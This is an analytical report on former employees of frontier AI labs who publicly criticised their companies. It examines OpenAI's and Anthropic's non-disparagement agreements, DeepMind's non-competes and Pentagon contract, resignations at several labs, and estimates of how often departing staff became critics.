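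Hinton's opinion of Google had worsened by 2025. That February, the company removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons designed to hurt people or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025).

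Hinton publicly criticized Google in 2025, two years after his well-known resignation, and seemed particularly disappointed by this reversal, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*. He also accused the big AI companies of lobbying for less regulation, and said they should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. CBS News asked the labs how much they spent, and none gave a number.

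### Military contracts and DeepMind's promises

The most detailed criticism of DeepMind by a former employee comes from Alex Turner, who was a research scientist there. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) described months of trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful" purposes, which he feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic had refused such terms, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and xAI agreed to terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026).

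Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. He also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have let Google supply the military but ruled out some uses and set up a review body to check its contracts. Hassabis told him to send it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received their assessment. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign an unrestricted deal, but in late April 2026 the press reported that it had signed one.

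Turner mainly accuses DeepMind of breaking its promises. Its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In 2018, Hassabis and DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. After the Pentagon deal, Hassabis insisted that Google's principles had not changed, although he had co-written the 2025 post announcing that Google had revised them.

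Turner is right that the prohibitions had gone, as anyone can check by comparing the two versions of the principles. He has less evidence about how the military uses Google's AI. He argued that Google can't know either, because the government won't tell the company each time it uses the AI in an attack. He also complained that the contract's ethical terms weren't binding. But he acknowledged that Google had apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review.

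Hassabis argued in Google's defence that it has to work with governments if democratic values are to prevail. Turner replied that Google could work with them and still refuse particular uses, as he had proposed. Anthropic had shown that a lab could refuse, but that refusing was expensive, and Google has many more government contracts to lose.

Others who resigned from Google in 2026 shared Turner's objection. Sofia Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on making electrical grids more efficient. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she left in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, and urged her colleagues to "stay human". According to TechRadar, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, wrote to colleagues that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". He worked on phones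 rather than frontier AI, so his criticism is of Google as a company rather than of its AI lab.

Two more researchers left DeepMind in September 2026. Josh Engels, from its AGI safety team, warned that AI could cause "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026) reported that Bilal Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than alignment research. Both concerns are closer to Hinton's 2023 warning than to Turner's complaint about broken promises.

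Some Google insiders had almost the opposite worry to OpenAI's critics. Three current DeepMind employees and one former employee anonymously told Fortune (2026) that delayed models, departures and the fight over defence contracts had left people wondering whether Google had "lost its way in the AI race".

### DeepMind's non-compete clauses

TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that DeepMind also uses non-compete clauses to keep some employees from joining a competitor for months after they leave. Some senior researchers reportedly face a year of "garden leave", during which Google pays them but they can't take another job. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. DeepMind is based in London, and British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, whereas California generally won't.

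Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, brought the clauses to wide attention in 2025 when he posted on X urging DeepMind's staff not to sign them. He criticised his former lab under his own name, but his complaint was about employment terms, and Microsoft would have found it easier to hire DeepMind's researchers without the clauses. Google said that it used them selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

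A non-compete clause doesn't forbid criticism, but it could discourage it, because Google is still paying people on garden leave, which is the position Hinton wanted to escape. People who hope to join another lab may also prefer not to seem troublesome. That would affect many of those who leave DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported a finding by the research firm Zeki that 25% of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

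### Anthropic's non-disparagement agreements

A few weeks after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the site that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant amount of money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise.

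Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had been removing them since 1 June 2024 because they conflicted with its mission. He added that Anthropic would not enforce existing terms against people who raised safety concerns, and that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so.

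McCandlish also wrote that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one when he left Anthropic in 2022, answered that his had very explicitly forbidden it. Habryka called McCandlish's statement a lie, while Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known about the secrecy terms. In a later reply (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*), McCandlish wrote that "we're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". He did not give the plain confirmation that Habryka wanted, but he dropped the suggestion that the wording had merely been unclear.

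Anthropic then released Nanda from his whole agreement, including on matters unrelated to safety. Nanda wrote that the company's position on other former employees was still unclear. McCandlish added that Anthropic would keep its own promises under these agreements, including those that bound both sides.

Anthropic's agreements put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's did. Severance is money an employee hasn't yet earned, so someone who refused to sign would typically lose a few weeks' or months' pay. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied a non-disparagement promise to vested equity, and Habryka knew of no case where it had. One participant in the discussion found similar clauses in two standard severance letters for start-ups, which suggests that Anthropic may have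 copied ordinary legal paperwork.

But the secrecy was just as harmful to outsiders. Anthropic presented itself as the more responsible lab, and nobody outside could tell whether its former staff stayed quiet because they were satisfied or because they had promised to. It isn't clear how many people signed such an agreement. One person who left in June 2023 said Anthropic had never offered them one.

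Anthropic also pointed to an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its safety policy, which was also open to former staff. An employee explained that reports went by default to McCandlish, who was then responsible for the policy, or to the board through Daniela Amodei. She was an awkward recipient for a complaint about the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because she is his sister. The employee agreed to suggest adding another director.

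### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, adding that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was real but inadequate. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making that decision alone.

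Neither company immediately responded when The Associated Press asked for comment, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

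OpenAI has usually disputed its critics' claims or promised improvements. Anthropic's leaders accepted most of what Coxon had said about the risk and kept building AI. They disagreed with him about whether a company that holds these views should continue because its competitors will.

Coxon's evidence about Anthropic's own conduct was thin. He had worked there only four months, and he told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Without an example, his criticism depends on the premise that racing is itself irresponsible, which people who think a careful lab should stay in the race would reject.

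Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it vested. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, although he still held equity in OpenAI, which could have tempted him to criticise only Anthropic.

### De Kraker and the safety staff at xAI

Benjamin De Kraker left Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025 over a post on X. In it, he ranked AI models by how well he thought they wrote code, and placed xAI's then unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's models. He said that xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and that he resigned rather than delete it.

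According to De Kraker, xAI considered Grok 3's existence confidential. Musk had already talked about the model in public, so this was a weak reason to threaten someone with dismissal. The predicted ranking is harder to judge. De Kraker had labelled it as his opinion, but readers could reasonably assume that an xAI employee had inside knowledge of Grok 3's performance. His complaint was about his freedom to speak, and he made no accusation about safety.

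In February 2026, two former xAI employees told The Verge that little remained of the company's safety organisation and that Musk wanted Grok to be "more unhinged" because he associated safety with censorship. Musk answered such criticism by saying that safety was everyone's job and didn't need a separate department. The two former employees were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how close they were to the safety work.

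### Blankevoort and Wynn-Williams at Meta

Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who had worked on Meta's Llama models, wrote a long essay for his colleagues as he left in 2025. The Information reported on it that July. He compared the culture of Meta's AI group to a spreading cancer and said constant performance reviews and layoffs made people afraid. He also thought most of the group didn't know its mission. Blankevoort said Meta's leaders responded positively and wanted to fix the problems.

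Blankevoort's criticism is closer to Mira Murati's 2022 complaints about chaos under Sam Altman than to anything Leike wrote. He was mainly explaining why Meta's AI work was going badly, although fear and confusion can also make a lab less safe, since frightened employees are less likely to report a problem. He is a borderline case for the count because he addressed the essay to colleagues and the public learned of it through the press.

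Sarah Wynn-Williams was a policy director at Facebook, now Meta, until 2017. She left before the company began building large language models, so she isn't a former employee of a frontier lab in the ordinary sense. But her case shows what can happen when a company enforces a non-disparagement clause.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), had accepted a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir that accused Meta's executives of misconduct, including in their dealings with China. Meta called the book false and defamatory and took her to private arbitration. The day after publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging the company. He thought Meta was likely to show that she had broken her agreement, but he did not decide whether the book was true.

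The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, which kept selling her memoir, and the dispute helped make it a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month but could not promote the book. In September 2025 a British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Jacob Hilton had argued that OpenAI was unlikely to enforce its agreements because doing so would make it look terrible. Meta was willing to accept the bad publicity of enforcing its own. After March 2025, former employees deciding whether to speak had good reason to take such agreements more seriously.

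### Why OpenAI has the most critics

OpenAI's behavior probably explains only part of why it had more public critics than its competitors. It did more than most to provoke criticism, above all by threatening people's vested equity. But if poor safety practices were enough to produce public critics, xAI should have had many more. xAI scored only 14 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, and Rosie Campbell, who had no reason to flatter OpenAI, testified that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

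Broken promises fit the pattern better. OpenAI had given its staff a Charter, a nonprofit board and a pledge of computing power for safety, and its critics repeatedly complained that it had abandoned these commitments. Google had made fewer such promises, but Hinton and later Turner criticised it for dropping the one about weapons. Someone who joins a company because of a promise has a personal reason to object when the company breaks it. Employees of xAI and Meta had less reason to feel betrayed.

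OpenAI's large number of safety-minded employees must also have mattered, since most of its critics came from safety and policy work. It can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic has many such people too. Part of the difference may be that fewer of them leave. According to Zeki figures reported by Fortune, in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Anthropic therefore had relatively few former employees who could criticise it. Meta had plenty, and its shortage of critics is easier to explain by what those people cared about.

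Anthropic's staff can apparently also be quite critical of the company without leaving. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for its central problem. He still works there, so this report does not include him among its named critics. Counting only former employees may therefore make a lab that tolerates open disagreement look more harmonious than it is.

The exposure of OpenAI's agreements helped some people to speak. Hilton, who had signed one, put his name to the "right to warn" letter less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing former staff from them. But Kokotajlo and Leike had spoken before the releases began. Anthropic promised that summer not to enforce its agreements against people who raised safety concerns, and no similar wave of criticism followed. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's promise was narrower and far fewer people may have signed its agreements.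 Still, it suggests that relaxing a ban on criticism makes little difference unless people already have something they want to say. At OpenAI, the agreements themselves also became a grievance.

Press attention probably explains the critics' fame better than their number. OpenAI was the best-known AI company in 2024, so a complaint about it made a better story than one about a less familiar lab. By 2026 that advantage had shrunk. Coxon's thread about Anthropic and OpenAI had 169 million views within days, which paddo put at 28 times the figure for Leike's resignation, implying about 6 million for Leike. Leike was much more senior and had more specific complaints, so audience size is a poor guide to the quality of a criticism. Journalists may also have missed less prominent critics of Google or Meta, which would make OpenAI's share look larger than it was.

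Stronger legal restraints are the least convincing explanation for why these labs have had fewer public critics than OpenAI, at least for the restraints that outsiders know about. DeepMind's non-competes limit where people can work, and Anthropic's agreements were backed only by severance pay. A former employee who commented under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* described the clause they had signed with Alphabet, Google's parent company, as more normal and limited in time. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause, but in a case about a memoir by someone who left in 2017. OpenAI's threat to vested equity was harsher than any of these, yet OpenAI had the most critics. However, secret agreements are hard to discover. Before the summer of 2024, nobody outside Anthropic could have ruled out such agreements there, and outsiders know very little about what xAI asks people to sign.

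## How common public criticism was

At least 22 former OpenAI employees publicly criticised the company under their own names between 2023 and 2025. They were probably between 1% and 5% of everyone who had left by then. But almost half of the people known to have left OpenAI's AGI safety work by August 2024 became critics.

### Counting OpenAI's named critics

Five former OpenAI employees signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* by name in June 2024, and twelve signed the court brief that Goldman reported on in April 2025. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright signed both, so 13 former OpenAI employees signed at least one of the two by name. Ziegler signed only the letter, and Adler, Campbell, Chowdhury, Krueger, Markov, Ngo, Sastry and Wu signed only the brief.

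Four more people criticised OpenAI without signing either document:

- Jan Leike, in his resignation posts of May 2024
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his June 2024 interview about security and his dismissal
- Suchir Balaji, in his interview and essay on copyright that October
- Miles Brundage, whose resignation essay was mild but who accused OpenAI in March 2025 of rewriting its history

Ten former employees signed *Not for Private Gain*, the letter to the attorneys general. Five of them, Scott Aaronson, Page Hedley, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar, were not among the 17 already counted, which brings the total to 22. Hedley had left OpenAI in 2018 and Stiennon in 2020, long before most of the events they were criticising.

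A few of these decisions could have gone the other way. Ziegler is on the list only because he signed the "right to warn" letter, which addressed the whole industry, so a stricter rule would leave him out. A looser rule would add Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who said damaging things about Sam Altman when lawyers questioned them under oath. The list also omits two former OpenAI employees who signed the letter anonymously, because either may have since signed something by name and could be counted twice. A search of every forum comment and podcast would no doubt find more critics.

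### Dividing by the number of people who had left

OpenAI doesn't publish how many people have left. The best available figure comes from *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which compiled a list of former staff in mid-2024 and found that more than 500 people might have signed the company's exit agreements. The 13 signatories of the letter and the brief would be 2.6% of 500, and all 22 critics would be 4.4%.

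Both percentages are probably too high. The list's compilers called it incomplete, and they relied on public information, with some data from a project called AI Watch. They were more likely to miss an office manager who left quietly than a researcher with many publications, and they were unlikely to miss a well-known critic. The gaps therefore mostly make critics look more common than they were.

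The list also included people who had never signed an exit agreement. Several wrote in to say so, and the authors corrected their post. Their inclusion doesn't affect this calculation, because everyone who left OpenAI could have criticised it as a former employee, whatever they signed. Kokotajlo and Krueger were not bound by the agreement either, and both are among the critics.

A more serious problem is that Balaji, Brundage, Campbell and Adler all left after the list came out, so they count as critics but aren't among the 500. The critics should be compared with everyone who had left by the end of 2025, and that number must be much larger because OpenAI had grown so much. It had 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer there from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote in a blog post that it grew from a little over 1,000 people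 to over 3,000 in his time, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

French-Owen also said that after a year he was in the top 30% of employees by length of service, which allows a rough estimate of how many people leave. If OpenAI had 3,000 employees, about 900 had been there at least as long as he had. About 1,000 people were there when he joined, so roughly 100 of them, or 10%, had left. These are round numbers, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. But if 10% of an average workforce of 2,000 left each year, another 300 people would have left in the 18 months to the end of 2025, for a total of about 800. The total would reach 1,500 only if the list missed many people or turnover was much faster.

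| Critics counted | 500 had left | 800 had left | 1,500 had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (the letter and the brief) | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 17 (plus Leike, Aschenbrenner, Balaji and Brundage) | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 22 (plus *Not for Private Gain*) | 4.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |

The most reasonable single estimate is just under 3%, the middle of the bottom row. Only a big error would change the general picture. Even if the count missed as many critics as it found, the total would be 44 among 800 people, or 5.5%.

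It is hard to say whether 3% is a lot, because nobody seems to have measured how many former employees of other companies publicly criticise them. Most people who leave a job never write anything about it. The same rough calculation isn't possible for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI or Meta's AI group, because there is no similar list of people who have left them, and each had only a handful of named critics before 2026.

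### The much higher rate among safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. The reported share grew slightly in retellings, from "nearly half" in Goldman's headline to "around half" in a later Fortune article and "more than half" in Obsolete.

Kokotajlo didn't list the 14, but press reports name 13. In May, Fortune (2024) described the departures of Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Saunders. Goldman added Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Six of the 13 (46%) are among the 22 critics: Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Markov and Wu. If 14 people left, the share is 43%.

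The rate is so much higher because more than a quarter of the critics were among these thirteen people, who would have made up less than 3% of a list of 500. People who took a job in AGI safety already thought that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, so they had more reason than a salesperson or a web developer to object if they thought OpenAI was being careless. They also saw more of the company's safety work.

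The group is so small that one more or one fewer critic would change the rate by about eight percentage points. Kokotajlo is himself a critic, and his estimate depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. He told Goldman that OpenAI still had other people working on the safety of its current models, and that some of the remaining AGI safety researchers had moved to teams where they could continue similar work.

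A broader definition would lower the rate, but not to the 3% estimated for the company as a whole. If 100 people had left OpenAI's safety and policy jobs by the end of 2025, and 15 of the 22 critics came from those jobs, the rate would be 15%, about five times the company-wide estimate.

Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was getting close to AGI and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that it welcomed rigorous debate about the risks. Goldman also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AI destroying humanity overblown. Someone who agrees with them would see the high rate only as evidence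 that people hired to work on AGI risks were worried about them. But Leike's complaint about compute and Saunders's about weak access controls didn't depend on AGI being near.

When Goldman's article appeared in August, only four of the thirteen (31%) had publicly criticised OpenAI. Markov and Wu joined them by signing the brief the following April, so their silence in August did not mean they were satisfied.

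### The canary proposal

Before May 2024, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed one of OpenAI's secret agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a solution based on the warrant canaries that some internet companies use. The US government can order a company to hand over customers' data and forbid it to mention the order, so these companies post a statement that they have never received such an order. If one arrives, they take the statement down, and readers can guess why.

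The proposal asked former OpenAI employees to say so publicly if they were free to criticise the company, so that their replies could be recorded in a spreadsheet. People who were still bound couldn't safely reply, but if nearly everyone else did, readers could work out who was probably still bound.

Silence is a strong clue that a former employee is barred from criticizing a lab only if most of those who are free to criticize it say so. If 20 of 100 former employees are barred and 70 of the other 80 say they are free, two-thirds of the 30 who stay silent are barred. If only five say they are free, 21% of the 95 who stay silent are barred, which is barely more than the 20% in the whole group.

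Few people had announced their release, so the second case is close to what happened. The authors were especially surprised by the silence of people who had gone on to jobs in AI policy and safety testing, since a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would seem to disqualify someone from evaluating it. Jacob Hilton, who had himself been released, offered more ordinary explanations: some people were still deciding what to say, most didn't want to be associated with a controversy, and most didn't want to disparage a former employer anyway. Former staff's private comments to Kelsey Piper suggest that Hilton was right.

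A warrant canary relies on the US government having much less power to make a company lie than to make it stay silent. One reader objected that a private contract might be able to require a false statement, so a lab that knew about canaries could try to write its next exit agreement to defeat them. The same reader doubted that OpenAI would succeed in suing a former employee for failing to lie.

Even a complete set of canaries would show only who was allowed to criticise OpenAI, not who wanted to. Another participant suggested a stricter test for deciding that an agreement had silenced someone. The test required that the person had to judge OpenAI while in a position of trust, that they said something bland, and that they later turned out to have known something bad that ordinary confidentiality would have let them reveal. That is a fair standard for accusing an individual, but outsiders could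 almost never show that a case met it.

OpenAI's releases from non-disparagement clauses did more than the canaries to make former employees' silence informative. If Piper was right that the company had released almost everyone, most people who stayed quiet after the summer of 2024 no longer did so because of such a clause. Their silence is somewhat better evidence that they had no serious complaint than silence a year earlier, though people have many other reasons to keep quiet.

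### Calvin French-Owen's favourable account

Many former employees may have liked working at OpenAI. French-Owen published his long blog post on 15 July 2025, about three weeks after he left. He had founded a successful company before joining OpenAI, where he helped build Codex, its coding assistant. Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* quotes him as writing, "I'm not sure I've ever worked on something so impactful in my life."

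He described a company where researchers started projects without asking permission and teams formed around the ones that looked promising. When he asked about plans for the next quarter, colleagues told him there weren't any. The company had three or four prototypes of Codex before it settled on one, which the team launched in seven weeks, often working until midnight and at weekends. He called the main software system "a bit of a dumping ground". He found the company very secretive and regularly learned its news from the press first. But he thought his colleagues wanted to do the right thing.

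French-Owen wrote that OpenAI had many people working on safety, more than its online critics might lead readers to expect. These staff focused on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons rather than theoretical ones such as AI seeking power. He also thought OpenAI should publish much more of this work.

Like Leike, French-Owen thought the company was not focused on the risks of much more powerful models, but he didn't consider this a scandal. A critic could have complained about some of the things he admired, such as launching a major product in seven weeks.

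French-Owen joined in the month OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, so he couldn't compare the company before and after. He worked on a product and probably had little reason to learn whether safety researchers were getting enough compute. But far more OpenAI employees had jobs like his than like Leike's. If most of them had similar experiences, a rate of 3% is about what one would expect even without threats or secret agreements.

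He is not among the 22, because his complaints were minor and his overall judgement was favourable. But sorting former employees into critics and everyone else can mislead, because it groups him with people who wrote nothing, even though he published his reservations.

### What surveys and anonymous sources add

A good anonymous survey would be much more informative than a count of public critics. AIWI has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. It asks what concerns them, what would stop them from raising it and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions about trivial details that only an insider would know. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the survey won't explain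 why OpenAI had so many more critics than its rivals. It is also aimed at current employees, while the critics counted above had left.

Labs may not welcome such research. AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking employees whether they supported internal channels for whistleblowers (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

Until AIWI reports, the available surveys are poor substitutes. In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) described a poll in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. A marketing company, Movchan Agency, ran the poll, and "AI workers" could include people at any business that uses AI. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so the 82% would include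 someone who didn't want to tell their boss that a chatbot demonstration was misleading.

*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) provides more careful evidence from a different industry. Employees of a consulting firm filled in a questionnaire and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated the workplace favourably and then raised a substantial concern about it. The sample is small and included no AI researchers, but the result suggests that a survey showing high satisfaction at a lab could still miss many concerns.

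Some public criticism is anonymous. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, only 13% of whom reported anonymously. By comparison, 6 of the 13 signatories of the "right to warn" letter (46%) were anonymous. These figures overstate the difference, because four of the six still worked at OpenAI, and only two of the eight former employees who signed withheld their names. The 13% is also probably too low, because anonymous whistleblowers leave less material for researchers to study. If a quarter of the former OpenAI employees who criticised the company did so anonymously, the 22 named critics would imply about 29 in all, which is still under 4% of 800.

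*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) covers the concerns of current employees. More than two dozen sources described a dangerously widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. That is more people than had publicly criticised OpenAI under their own names in three years. Mills was reporting on two companies in November 2026, when the models were far more powerful, so the article can't show what employees thought in 2024. It does show that a lab can have many worried employees but very few named critics.

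By then some employees had also become willing to speak openly without resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the main difference from earlier resignations was the public support of important staff who were still at Anthropic.

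## What delayed former employees from speaking

Some former OpenAI employees criticised the company within days of leaving, while others took years. OpenAI's exit agreements, the usual explanation for the delays, seem to have silenced a few people. But Beth Barnes, who had signed one, thought other pressures did more to keep researchers quiet, and most of those who first criticised the company after it withdrew the agreements had other reasons for speaking when they did.

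### How long the critics took

The table shows when 13 people left OpenAI and when they first publicly criticized the labs, including OpenAI. Where someone's exact leaving date isn't public, the gap between the two dates is given as a range.

| Person | Left OpenAI | First public criticism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | 23 October 2024 (announced) | 23 October 2024 | None |
| Jan Leike | 16 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 day |
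| Gretchen Krueger | 14 May 2024 (gave notice) | 22 May 2024 | 8 days |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | By 17 May 2024 | Under 7 weeks |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 (dismissed) | 4 June 2024 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| Suchir Balaji | August 2024 | 23 October 2024 | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Steven Adler | Mid-November 2024 | Late January 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| William Saunders | 15 February 2024 | 4 June 2024 | Almost 16 weeks |
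| Jeffrey Wu | Between May and August 2024 | 11 April 2025 | 7 to 11 months |
| Jacob Hilton | Spring 2023 | 24 May 2024 | Just over a year |
| Daniel Ziegler | 2021 | 4 June 2024 | About 3 years |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei | 2020 | None of their own; a 2025 book reported private remarks | Over 4 years |

The median gap between leaving and publicly criticising a lab is about two and a half months in the table. This generously counts Brundage's resignation essay, which was mild, and Adler's first post, which was about the whole industry. If we counted only their first criticisms of OpenAI in particular, in March and April 2025, the median would be between four and five months. The median for all 22 named critics would also be longer than the table's. At least 12 of them took more than three months, unless some had spoken earlier without attracting notice.

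A bigger problem is that the table leaves out everyone who never spoke. If about 800 people had left OpenAI by the end of 2025 and only 22 had criticised it, the typical former employee's gap between leaving and speaking has no end date. The same is true even of the thirteen people known to have left AGI safety work by August 2024, because the median would be the seventh person's gap and only six had spoken. People who left recently have also had less time to speak, so someone who resigned in November 2025 and speaks out in 2028 can't appear in a table made now.

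A former employee may speak out years after leaving because the issue is new, not because they were holding back. Page Hedley left OpenAI in 2018 and signed *Not for Private Gain* seven years later, when the restructuring plan he opposed was four months old.

### Equity and the right to sell it

Hilton is the clearest case of someone who kept quiet because of money. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes a post of 24 May 2024 in which Hilton said he had signed the exit agreement "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". He posted this after a year of silence, the day after OpenAI began releasing people from restrictions in these agreements.

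Saunders remained worried even after his release. He told TIME in June 2024 that he had signed the agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. Because of the interview, he said, "I might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". OpenAI had already told him that it didn't intend to enforce the agreement, but it still ran the tender offers. Before the releases he had been much more guarded, answering "No comment" when a reader of his online resignation notice asked what had prompted him to post it.

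In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to punish critics by keeping them out of tender offers. OpenAI repeated that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That did not address access to tender offers, though in June OpenAI had promised equal access to these sales. Press Herald (2024) quoted a statement in which Altman wrote that he wanted current and former staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns.

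### Confidentiality

The releases still left former employees bound by confidentiality. Saunders and Kokotajlo both told TIME that broad confidentiality agreements made speaking risky even without a ban on criticism. The "right to warn" signatories made the same complaint, and Platformer noted that they called OpenAI reckless without giving many details.

Some former employees may have had no details to offer, but Saunders probably did. Three months later, he described specific weaknesses in OpenAI's access controls to senators. He also told them that if they wanted to hear from insiders, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection.

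The secrecy clause in the exit agreement delayed a former employee from 2017 who wanted to speak but first asked human resources for permission to mention their release. In the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they admitted that they might have been "unusually cautious or pedantic". The delay can't have lasted more than a few weeks.

### Barnes's account of the other pressures

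In a comment under the same post, Barnes listed what she saw as the biggest forces against safety-related criticism of labs: first confidentiality, then the labs' informal power over people, then researchers' wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She did not include non-disparagement clauses.

Barnes used "informal power" to mean anything a lab can do without going to court. A lab might be slightly less willing to collaborate on research with a critic, or apply stricter confidentiality to them than to other people. More seriously, it might lie to its staff about the critic or fire the critic's friends. Even after an employee leaves, OpenAI can make life difficult for their former colleagues. Barnes gave no examples of a lab doing so.

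Helen Toner's experience may have made such fears more believable. She said that after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board. OpenAI didn't respond to Hetzner's request for comment. One commenter on the canary proposal cited the episode as a reason to fear losing money for displeasing Altman, regardless of the contract's terms.

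Former employees could also expect some disapproval from colleagues they respected. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued that safety work there depended on people keeping each other's confidences, and called the "right to warn" letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His point about trust was reasonable and his criticism wasn't retaliation, but it could still make someone with friends at the company hesitate to speak.

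Barnes's ranking partly reflects her own position. She sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023, after pledging in 2021 to give away 80% of it, so she had much less to lose than Hilton or Saunders. She was also describing labs in general, including people who still worked at them, for whom informal power matters more. She thought the agreement had some effect on her, but mainly because she wanted "a reputation for abiding by things I signed" so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

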